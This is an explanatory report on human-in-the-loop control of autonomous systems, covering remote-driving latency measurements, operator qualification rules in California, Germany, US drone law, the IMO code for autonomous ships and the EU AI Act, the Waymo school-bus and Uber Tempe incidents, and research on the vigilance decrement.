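# Qualified operators and timely response in human-in-the-loop control of autonomous systems

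## What are the two requirements, and where do they come from?

In human-in-the-loop control, a machine can do some of its work alone but depends on a person either to steer it continuously or to approve each action beforehand. Armed drones and some cars work this way, and governments that are reluctant to let such machines operate alone often require a human operator. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) condenses US rules for weapons and road vehicles into two requirements for this kind of control. A qualified person must be actively present, and the system must complete its tasks within a time that fits what the operator intends.

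### One turn around the loop

In Las Vegas, the company Vay rents out cars that arrive with nobody inside. A professional driver at a station with a steering wheel, pedals and monitors drives the car to the customer over the mobile network and parks it after the rental. Vay's *How we make remote driving possible* describes cameras that cover all sides of the car, a microphone for road sounds, and connections through several 4G and 5G providers. The service opened in January 2024, and *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) includes footage of one of the cars from 5 September 2026. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

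Hans, Walter and Ross (2024) explain in *Our teledriving-first approach*, an article for Vay, that the remote driver performs the whole driving task, including operating the turn signals and windscreen wipers. They call this person the human in the loop.

If a van pulls out ahead of a remotely driven car, steering around it involves six steps: sensing, display, perception, decision, command and effect. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) timed the steps performed by the machine, using a research car in Luxembourg. The car was in a parking lot, connected over a commercial 5G network to the operator's steering wheel in a nearby building.

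In the sensing and display stages, the camera took about 120 milliseconds to deliver a picture, the car's computer 39 to prepare it, the network 15 to carry it, the station about 10 to process it and the monitor about 8 to show it. The operator therefore saw the scene about 193 milliseconds late. The experiment left out the next stages, perception and decision, because they happen in the operator's head. In the command stage, the two computers took roughly 25 milliseconds to read and process the turn of the wheel, and the network took 10 to carry the command. The car's steering then took about 270 milliseconds to move, the longest step. The delay from the operator's wheel to the car's wheel was 306 milliseconds, which brought the measured total to 499.

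The two trips across the network take about 25 milliseconds, a twentieth of the total delay, so a faster network would hardly have helped this car. Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting everything they could measure and attributing the rest to those parts. A parked car with good reception is also an easy case, and a prototype may be slower than a commercial product. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual end-to-end target for remote driving.

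*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured a delay of about 202 milliseconds from camera to screen, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres. Over the full 499-millisecond delay, the car would travel a little more than 4 metres, not counting the time the driver needs to notice the van.

Vay's cars monitor the delay on their link. If the delay is too large or lasts too long, the car slows down with its hazard lights on, stopping fully if necessary. Vay set these limits by adding artificial delay in more than 1,000 tests on private ground, but Hans and colleagues do not say what the limits are.

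### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller decides on a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the human version to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers, in which this circuit extends to a person. They note that keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only that the colleague gets the information. They object to using the phrase for AI systems that make decisions, which in their view have no such circuit.

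Three terms have grown out of this picture:

- **Human-in-the-loop** control: the system's action depends on a person's continuing input, or on a person's approval before each action.
- **Human-on-the-loop** control: the system acts by itself, and a person can override it.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop** control: the system acts by itself, and nobody can intervene while it does.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) helped establish these terms in the debate over weapons. It defined in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". Usage still varied, and Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Department of Defense used "semi-autonomous weapon system" for much the same thing.

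Most of the disagreement is over the first term, "in the loop". Firlej and Taeihagh use it in two ways. Their chapter on weapons follows the 2012 definition, under which a single command before the weapon fires is enough. In their final typology, in-the-loop control means "constant and uninterrupted physical control", such as a person driving a car.

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) use "in the loop" to mean that no action happens without a person's approval, which is nearly the opposite of driving. They consider this suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies the same meaning to software agents, where a person approves every consequential action before it runs. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy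 AI* (2019), written by an expert group, gives the loosest definition, the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces. A supervisor who could step in at every cycle but never has to would meet that definition, though most other authors would describe the same supervisor as on the loop.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying the person's role by what happens if they do nothing. If the process then yields no decision, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. They apply this test to a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Level 6 is only one more small step on the scale, but there a person who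 is distracted or slow in effect approves the suggestion.

The test applies to each function separately, so a single machine can fall into several categories. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The person is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route, but can only adjust the settings for the braking beforehand.

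Remote driving fits the test less neatly. When an operator withholds approval from a planned action, things stay as they were, and a late answer usually only delays the action. But a car that is already moving keeps moving when the steering command comes late. Delay is therefore dangerous in itself under continuous control, whereas the greater danger with approval is that the operator says yes too quickly or without thinking. From here on, this report uses "human-in-the-loop control" for both forms, and "continuous control" or "approval" where the difference matters. Firlej and Taeihagh attach their two requirements to continuous control.

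### How Firlej and Taeihagh arrived at the requirements

Firlej, a legal scholar at Oxford, and Taeihagh, a policy scholar in Singapore, thought the debate had stalled because people couldn't agree on a definition of "autonomy". They asked instead what governments require of the people around the machine. They chose two US departments with opposing official positions. The Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, required human judgment over the use of force. The Department of Transportation, in its 2018 guidance, *AV 3.0*, stopped assuming that a vehicle's driver is human.

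They read the documents from the top down, starting with each department's general policy and moving to the more detailed rules that spell it out. For weapons, these included army targeting procedures, procurement manuals and the rules for legal review. For vehicles, they used the laws of selected states, because the states had written most of the specific requirements. All the documents were public and dated from 2012 to 2018, so the study predates commercial services such as Vay's.

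Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledge that they studied how officials translate a policy into rules, which they call operationalization, and not what happens when people apply the rules. They did not observe operators or compare accident rates. They also note that the military's rules of engagement are partly secret and may contain further requirements for operators. Their two requirements therefore summarize what officials asked for on paper, and the study has no data on whether systems that meet them are safer.

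The typology that came out of the reading has two branches. Direct control is a person's physical ability to decide what the system does while it runs. Indirect control, or control by design, happens beforehand, through software testing, legal review and, in principle, ethical rules for unavoidable accidents. The conditions for the three kinds of direct control are these:

| Kind of direct control | Who operates | Who intervenes | Conditions in Firlej and Taeihagh |
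|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Person | Person | Active presence of a qualified operator; the system completes tasks "in a timeframe consistent with operator intentions" |
| Human-on-the-loop | System | Person | Presence of an operator; a manual override that works at any time; relevant credentials |
| Remote control | System or person | Person | A link to a qualified operator; two-way communication; monitoring information |

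Remote control overlaps with the other two kinds. A Vay driver who steers one car remotely is in the loop. Under the California rules that Firlej and Taeihagh describe, remote operators monitor several self-driving cars and take over if needed, so they are on the loop.

In the first row, Firlej and Taeihagh merged the in-the-loop conditions from their separate summaries for weapons and vehicles, and widened "driver's licence" to "qualified". The conditions for weapons are an operator's active presence and the timeframe clause, with no mention of qualifications. The only condition for vehicles is the active presence of a driver with a driver's licence, with no mention of time.

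The timeframe clause has also moved, from on-the-loop to in-the-loop control. Firlej and Taeihagh introduce it as the directive's version of a "finger on the button", a last resort for stopping a weapon that is already engaging targets by itself. They say the literature calls this on-the-loop control. But their tables put the clause in the in-the-loop row and give the on-the-loop row no time condition, although a person who must catch a machine's mistake is the most likely to run out of time.

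### Two meanings of "timely"

The timeframe requirement concerns the machine, which must do what the operator wants soon enough to produce the intended result. The Luxembourg test car, for example, had a 306-millisecond delay between the operator's wheel and the car's wheel.

"Timely" can also describe the person, who has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and act before it is too late. Firlej and Taeihagh use it this way when they warn that vehicles could collide if a driver cannot regain control in time. Most of the accidents and experiments in this field concern this second meaning.

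A system can satisfy the first meaning and fail the second. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a hypothetical "Weapon B" that picks its own targets and gives its operator a very short time to veto each engagement, and they ask whether a person really controls it. The weapon might obey every veto instantly, but the time might still run out before the operator has understood what it is aiming at. A requirement that refers to the operator's intentions can't be assessed until the operator has formed one.

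Some simple arithmetic shows how much this leaves out. The full response time is

response time = delay to the screen + the person's delay + delay from command to effect.

Suppose the remote driver needs one second to notice the van and decide to swerve. With the Luxembourg figures, the video takes 0.193 seconds to reach the screen and the car takes 0.306 seconds to carry out the order. The total is about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 12.5 metres. Carrying out the order takes only a fifth of that time. The video delay is hard to classify, because the machine causes it but it occurs before the driver has decided what the machine should do. On a strict reading, the timeframe requirement excludes this delay, so a manufacturer could meet it even with a slow camera.

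### What the paper leaves undefined

Firlej and Taeihagh do not define a qualified operator. They come closest with "relevant credentials" and, for vehicles, the driver's licence. The term could mean only that, or it could mean something as demanding as Vay's standard. Vay's remote drivers first qualify to supervise the car from inside, then train at the station, where they learn to cope with the delay, and then drive under supervision before they work commercially.

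The paper does not define "active presence" either. The in-the-loop row requires it, while the on-the-loop row requires only "presence". The paper quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. Being at the controls is evidently not enough, but the two authors found no rule that specified what else the operator must do. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. required a licensed driver in the control seat, prepared to take over, but did not specify which driving tasks that person had to perform or when.

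The paper gives no response time in seconds for any system. A single number could hardly work, since a swerve is more urgent than a lane change, but Firlej and Taeihagh also offer no method for deriving one. They leave the task to standards bodies, which had so far paid more attention to the software, and urge them to write requirements for operators, override functions and communication links.

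## What makes an operator qualified?

The vehicle rules that Firlej and Taeihagh reviewed required little more than a driver's licence. Newer rules have five kinds of requirements: a general licence, training on the particular system, recent practice, fitness for duty, and authority to act. An operator who lacks any one of these may be unable to do the job.

### The five parts

A general licence shows that its holder once passed a state test on the rules of the road, the air or the sea and on handling an ordinary vehicle. It covers what all vehicles of that kind have in common. Someone with no other qualification may still be unable to cope at a remote driving station, where the picture arrives a fifth of a second late and the operator cannot feel the vehicle brake or corner.

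Training on the particular system is meant to fill that gap. Germany's ordinance on remote driving, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), lists eleven subjects that the training must include. They include the causes of latency and how a driver can compensate for it, possible faults in the video link, the handover of control, and cybersickness, the nausea that moving images on a screen cause in some people. Such training goes out of date when the system changes. A software update can change what an automated car can handle by itself, and an operator who learned the old limits will then misjudge when to trust the car. The ordinance therefore requires the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, to give drivers further training after technical or operational changes.

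Recent practice matters because a course completed two years ago shows only that the operator could do the task then. Hours on duty are a poor substitute for practice, since someone who has supervised an automated car for a thousand hours may have steered it for only three of them.

Fitness for duty covers eyesight, hearing, sleep, alcohol and drugs. A German ordinance holds remote drivers to the medical standard for people who carry passengers, such as taxi drivers. It also excludes anyone with a hearing loss of 60% or more and requires drivers to be able to read the control station's screen. Because a medical examination can't show how well a driver slept the night before, the ordinance also applies the legal limits on driving hours and rest. Fitness does not include whether the operator is paying attention at a given moment, which is part of presence.

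Authority to act means that the operator may stop or overrule the system without asking anyone and has a control for doing so. Without it, even a skilled operator can only watch. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rules require remote staff to be able to immobilise a test car and bring it to a controlled stop in its path. Authority can also cause problems when operators don't know enough about what is in front of the machine to use their control over it well.

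An operator needs authority over the system, not just legal responsibility for it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in 2026. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship under this code even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. A master on shore could therefore be answerable for a collision they had no means of preventing.

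### What the current rules demand

California revised its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. They include standards for remote staff that cover licences, permits and training, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The testing rules distinguish remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal while it keeps driving itself. Germany's ordinance covers only remote driving.

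The United States is changing its drone rules. The existing rule, Part 107, dates from 2016 and applies to drones of up to 55 pounds. These must generally stay within sight, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The pilot needs a personal certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires a written test but no flying test. A proposed Part 108 would make longer flights routine. It would require an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and, where the operation needs them, flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly. Both would need training, but neither would need an individual pilot certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025. *FAA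 Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July 2026 and faced a deadline of 7 December.

The code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) stresses that it is not mandatory. Ship's officers normally qualify under STCW, a 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. For staff in a remote operations centre, the code provides only that national authorities "may" consider those standards (Infomarine, *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*). Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* describes this as a decision "for the present". Under the code, crew on board and on shore should be able to interpret the system's output, supervise the system, check the decisions it initiates,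 and override it if necessary (Shipping Telegraph, *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*).

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a more general approach. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The Act sets no examination or minimum experience. It also leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws, so these two articles do not directly govern a remote driver in Hamburg. They are more relevant to uses such as recruitment or credit scoring.

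| Rule and role | Status | Licence or certificate | Training, practice and fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California testing rules, remote driver | Revised 28 April 2026 | Remote driver permit; licence valid for the vehicle type; licensed for three years; no more than one violation point; no fault in a crash that injured or killed someone; no conviction for driving under the influence in ten years | Company training and certification for each driving task; company describes how it will limit fatigue |
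| California testing rules, remote assistant | Revised 28 April 2026 | Any valid driver's licence | Company training and certification for each type of request |
| German ordinance, remote driver | In force from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030 | Age 21; EU, EEA or Swiss licence for the vehicle class, held for three years without a break; no more than three penalty points | Training in eleven subjects; regular skill checks; medical standard for carrying passengers; rest times; one vehicle at a time |
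| US Part 107, drone pilot | In force since 2016 | FAA remote pilot certificate, from age 16 | Written test; refresher training every 24 months |
| US Part 108, supervisor and flight coordinator | Proposed 7 August 2025; not final on 3 December 2026 | No individual pilot certificate | Training for each role |
| IMO code, remote operations centre | Voluntary since 1 July 2026; mandatory code expected 1 January 2032 | Left to national authorities, which "may" consider STCW | Ability to interpret, supervise and override |
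| EU AI Act, oversight staff | 2024 text: from 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses; Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay this to 2 December 2027 at the latest | None | "Necessary competence, training and authority" |

Nearly all of these rules leave the company to train its own staff and judge whether the training has worked. In California, the manufacturer certifies its remote drivers and describes the course to the department. In Germany, the keeper trains the staff and documents the training for the authorities. Part 107 is the exception because the FAA sets the test, but Part 108 would abandon that approach. Autonomy Global's *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes the change as a radical shift from licensing individual pilots towards recurrent training that the company organises by role. For ships, gCaptain notes that competency frameworks and certification pathways for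 remote centres still have to be developed.

There are decent reasons to let a company certify its own operators. It knows its system better than any state examiner, and it changes the system too often for a fixed examination to keep up. But the company deciding who passes also needs enough certified people to fill its shifts.

The rules differ most on recent practice. German keepers must regularly check that their drivers still handle the task reliably, by accompanying or recording drives or by testing the drivers in a simulator. They may not use a driver who fails. The ordinance doesn't define "regularly", which could arguably mean every month or every two years. California's provisions on remote drivers require no repeat test. The state requires test drivers who sit inside the car to practise recovering from hazardous situations. For remote drivers, whose view of the road is worse, the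 only training subjects it names are the automated driving system, the procedures for escalating a problem, and the remote-driving tools. The company must assess whether a remote driver is ready for each type of task, but the text doesn't require that assessment to cover emergencies.

The German ordinance requires remote drivers to be physically in Germany and forbids them to drive more than one vehicle at a time. California's provisions on remote staff contain neither condition, but a company that uses remote assistants must explain to the department how it decides how many need to be available.

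### Does a remote assistant need a driver's licence?

California sets much weaker requirements for a remote assistant than for a remote driver. The assistant must hold a valid driver's licence, but doesn't need a state permit, a clean driving record or to have held the licence for a minimum period.

The gap is widest for heavy trucks, which the 2026 rules allow on Californian roads without a driver for the first time. A remote driver of such a truck must meet federal knowledge and skill standards for commercial drivers, follow truckers' limits on working hours and, for most trucks of this size, take part in drug and alcohol testing. A remote assistant for the same truck could hold just an ordinary car licence. Yet the rules provide for a remote assistant choosing the truck's route around a road closure, where bridge heights and weight limits matter, and they forbid relying only on ordinary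 mapping programs for that decision. The assistant's training for such requests would have to cover the knowledge of trucks that a car licence doesn't require.

There is a case for the lighter requirement. The assistant doesn't steer, the car keeps checking for obstacles whatever advice it gets, and a late answer usually causes only a delay. Interpreting a confusing scene on a screen is also a different skill from handling a truck, and the test for a commercial licence covers very little of it.

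A remote assistant can decide where a car should go without steering it. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports that a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb.

Much of the disagreement arises because a driving test examines both control of the vehicle and knowledge of traffic law. An assistant has little use for vehicle-control skills, but anyone whose answer can set a car in motion can hardly do without knowing traffic law. California's requirement of a valid licence is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for that knowledge. Traffic law differs from place to place, and companies must record which jurisdiction issued each assistant's licence, which suggests that it need not be California.

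Drone and ship rules are moving in the same direction as California's. Part 108 would drop the personal certificate for people who oversee flights that the aircraft largely carry out themselves, and the IMO code leaves the question open for staff on shore. Regulators have so far required the strictest credentials for operating the controls directly. As machines do more of the steering, the most consequential task left for a person may be approving or rejecting a proposed action, and several of these rules set their lowest requirements for that task.

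### Do credentials predict performance?

Aviation has the longest record on this question, because airline pilots hold demanding licences but leave most of the flying to the autopilot. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, who land often. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. All 126 were working airline pilots, so their licences alone would not have shown which of them flew better.

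Operators' mental skills may fade before their manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, but the result is a concern for remote operators, whose job is mostly to work out what is happening from a screen.

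Newer evidence from medicine raises the possibility that experienced specialists can lose some of their skill within months of AI being introduced, with no change in their credentials. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in all. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

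How far this applies to remote operators depends on their daily work. Vay's drivers steer cars regularly, so they get constant practice. A remote driver who steps in only when an automated car is stuck is like the long-haul pilot, and gets less practice as the car improves. Suppose a company has 50 remote drivers and its cars need 1,000 two-minute interventions a week. Each driver then steers for 40 minutes a week. If better software cuts the number of interventions to 100, each driver steers for only four minutes with the same staff. Employing fewer drivers would restore their practice, but would leave fewer people available when many cars get stuck at once. Simulator sessions are the obvious remedy, and the German ordinance at least allows keepers to use simulators for their regular checks.

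Hardly any published research has examined who is suited to remote driving itself or what qualifications they need. The minimum age of 21, the three years with a licence and the eleven subjects are reasonable judgements, but nobody has yet shown that they separate safe remote drivers from unsafe ones.

Germany's ordinance requires every keeper to have independent researchers study how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote drivers themselves, and whether the ordinance's requirements make sense. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the earliest deadline is December 2028, two years before the ordinance expires. Every remote driver in the studies will be at least 21 and will have held a licence for three years, so the studies will lack a younger or less experienced group for comparison. Researchers could learn more from what varies between companies,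 such as the length of the training or the frequency of the checks.

### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

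The car had stopped correctly and set off again after a person gave it the wrong answer. In Baum and Laux's terms, the assistant seems to have been a gate, someone whose approval the car was waiting for. The preliminary report does not establish whether the car would have stayed stopped without an answer.

Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus. Three went by in the lane next to it, one passed on the Waymo car's side of the road, and one followed the Waymo car. Their drivers presumably had licences and could see the bus directly. One street on one morning is limited evidence, but having a licence evidently didn't guarantee that a driver would stop for a school bus. A stricter licence requirement for the assistant might not have changed the answer either.

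Was the assistant's training at fault, or the display, or the question? The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its preliminary report doesn't describe the assistant's training, the pictures on the screen, the time taken to answer or the choice of possible answers. Each explanation would leave different traces:

- **Training.** The assistant saw the lights and the stop arms clearly but didn't recognise what they meant. Other assistants with the same training would then probably make the same mistake when shown the same pictures.
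- **Display.** The pictures didn't show the signals. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so a still image or a jerky video could miss it. The stop arms should have been easier to see, because they were on the side of the bus that faced the Waymo car, but the three vehicles in the lane between them may have blocked the view for a moment.
- **Question.** The wording combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was something else or that the bus had its signals off. An assistant who was sure about the bus but couldn't make out the signals had no accurate way to say so with a yes or a no.

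Of the three possible causes, only the weakness of the question is visible from the wording alone, but that doesn't make it the cause. All three could have contributed, and the assistant may also have been tired or hurried. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo had already tried to solve the problem with a software update meant to keep its cars stationary at school buses. It says it had finished installing the update by mid-November 2025, but most of the known violations came after that. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, began examining whether the fix was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district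 documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The figures don't show how many violations followed an assistant's answer.

Where an assistant's answer was to blame, better bus recognition would help only if the car also gave more weight to its own detections. Waymo could make the car stay put whenever its sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant replies. It could also require a second assistant to confirm a "No". The EU AI Act already has a similar rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, under which two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Getting a second answer would take too long when a car needs to swerve, but a car already stopped for a school bus has time to wait for one.

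## When does an operator count as present?

An operator's attention can lapse within seconds, even while their licence, training record and medical certificate remain valid. An operator can satisfy many of the rules on presence just by sitting in the right seat.

### Four grades of presence

An operator can be present in at least four senses, and different rules secure different ones.

| Grade | What the operator does | What helps to secure it | What can still go wrong |
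|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Sits in the driver's seat, or at a station with a working link | Laws requiring a licensed driver in the control seat; seat and belt sensors; monitoring of the link | The operator is asleep |
| Watching | Looks at the road or the screen | Cameras that track the eyes; a second person in the vehicle; limits on working hours | The operator is thinking about something else |
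| Aware | Understands the situation and what the system will probably do next | Nothing directly; training and good displays make it possible | The operator misreads the situation |
| Available | Has the controls within reach and no competing task | Hands-on-wheel rules; Germany's limit of one vehicle per remote driver; enough staff | The operator acts quickly but wrongly |

State laws that require a driver to be prepared to take over seem intended to ensure that the driver is available, but a police officer looking through the window can confirm only that someone is in the driver's seat.

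An operator can reach one grade without the others. A remote assistant waiting for the next request is available but knows nothing yet about the car that will send it. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots at the controls were connected, watching and available, since they were awake, had their instruments in front of them and were flying by hand. But they were not aware of the aircraft's state. They never recognised that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

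Awareness is the hardest grade to ensure because nobody can observe it from outside. The EU AI Act's design requirements and the IMO code's list of abilities concern what an operator should be able to understand, but they cannot establish what a particular operator understands at a given moment.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene if it made a mistake. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB matched the car's data with video from a camera that faced the operator.

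The operator was well qualified by the standards of the time. She had a driver's licence, had completed three weeks of training, and had finished this test route 73 times with the automated system on. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience, her knowledge of the system and fatigue as factors in the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
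| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will carry on along the next lane | Looking down, though an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle and ignores her earlier movements | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing the brakes | Looks up |
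| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it in time. The investigators visited the site at the same time of night and could see considerably further than the video from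 the car's forward cameras suggests. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which would have left almost no margin.

Uber's measures for keeping the operator present addressed different degrees of presence. The automated system switched off if she unbuckled her seat belt, so she had to stay in the seat. Uber's procedures also required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, which would have made her available, but nothing in the car checked whether she did. The inward-facing camera could have shown supervisors that she wasn't watching the road, but they rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed the phone.

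The car's emergency logic nevertheless depended on her full attention. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the system delayed emergency braking for a second to check the hazard and let the operator take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations without the driver responding.

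The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor oversight contributing. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less carefully when it seldom fails. That explanation is plausible, since Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the operator also chose to watch television at work. The crash is therefore weak evidence about what happens to people who try to keep watching.

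### Why watching gets worse with time

The evidence on people who do try goes back to 1943, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. He had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its rare double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) counts it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

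*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) summarises the remedies Mackworth also tested. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This counts against any rule that simply tells an operator to stay alert. Motivation may still matter, since Lupiáñez and colleagues cite recent experiments in which greater interest in the task slowed the decline, but an instruction does little to make a task interesting.

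Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers could miss hazards because they become worse at telling a hazard from a harmless event (a loss of sensitivity), because they want more evidence before they respond (a shift in criterion), or because they stop attending altogether for a few moments (a lapse).

A standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer starts a watch by catching 80% of hazards and wrongly reporting 2% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. Later the observer catches only 60%. If the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed and only the criterion has shifted, false alarms should fall to about 0.4%. In a test with 100 harmless events, that is a drop from two false alarms to fewer than one, which is too small to detect reliably. A more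 cautious observer can therefore look like a less perceptive one.

Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate discuss, tested this possibility by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of other kinds of creature as decoys, so that false alarms would be common enough to measure. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the decoys, they found that people became more cautious over time but did not lose sensitivity. Other researchers dispute their methods and conclusions.

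Recent replications confirm the decline but haven't settled its cause. Klein and Feltmate had participants complete four full sessions of a modern attention test. Sensitivity fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and participants also became more cautious. Another group had found a similar fall with the same test. But when researchers reanalysed a large set of results from the test using another method, they found more lapses and no longer found evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the newest studies of this kind support only caution and lapses as robust causes.

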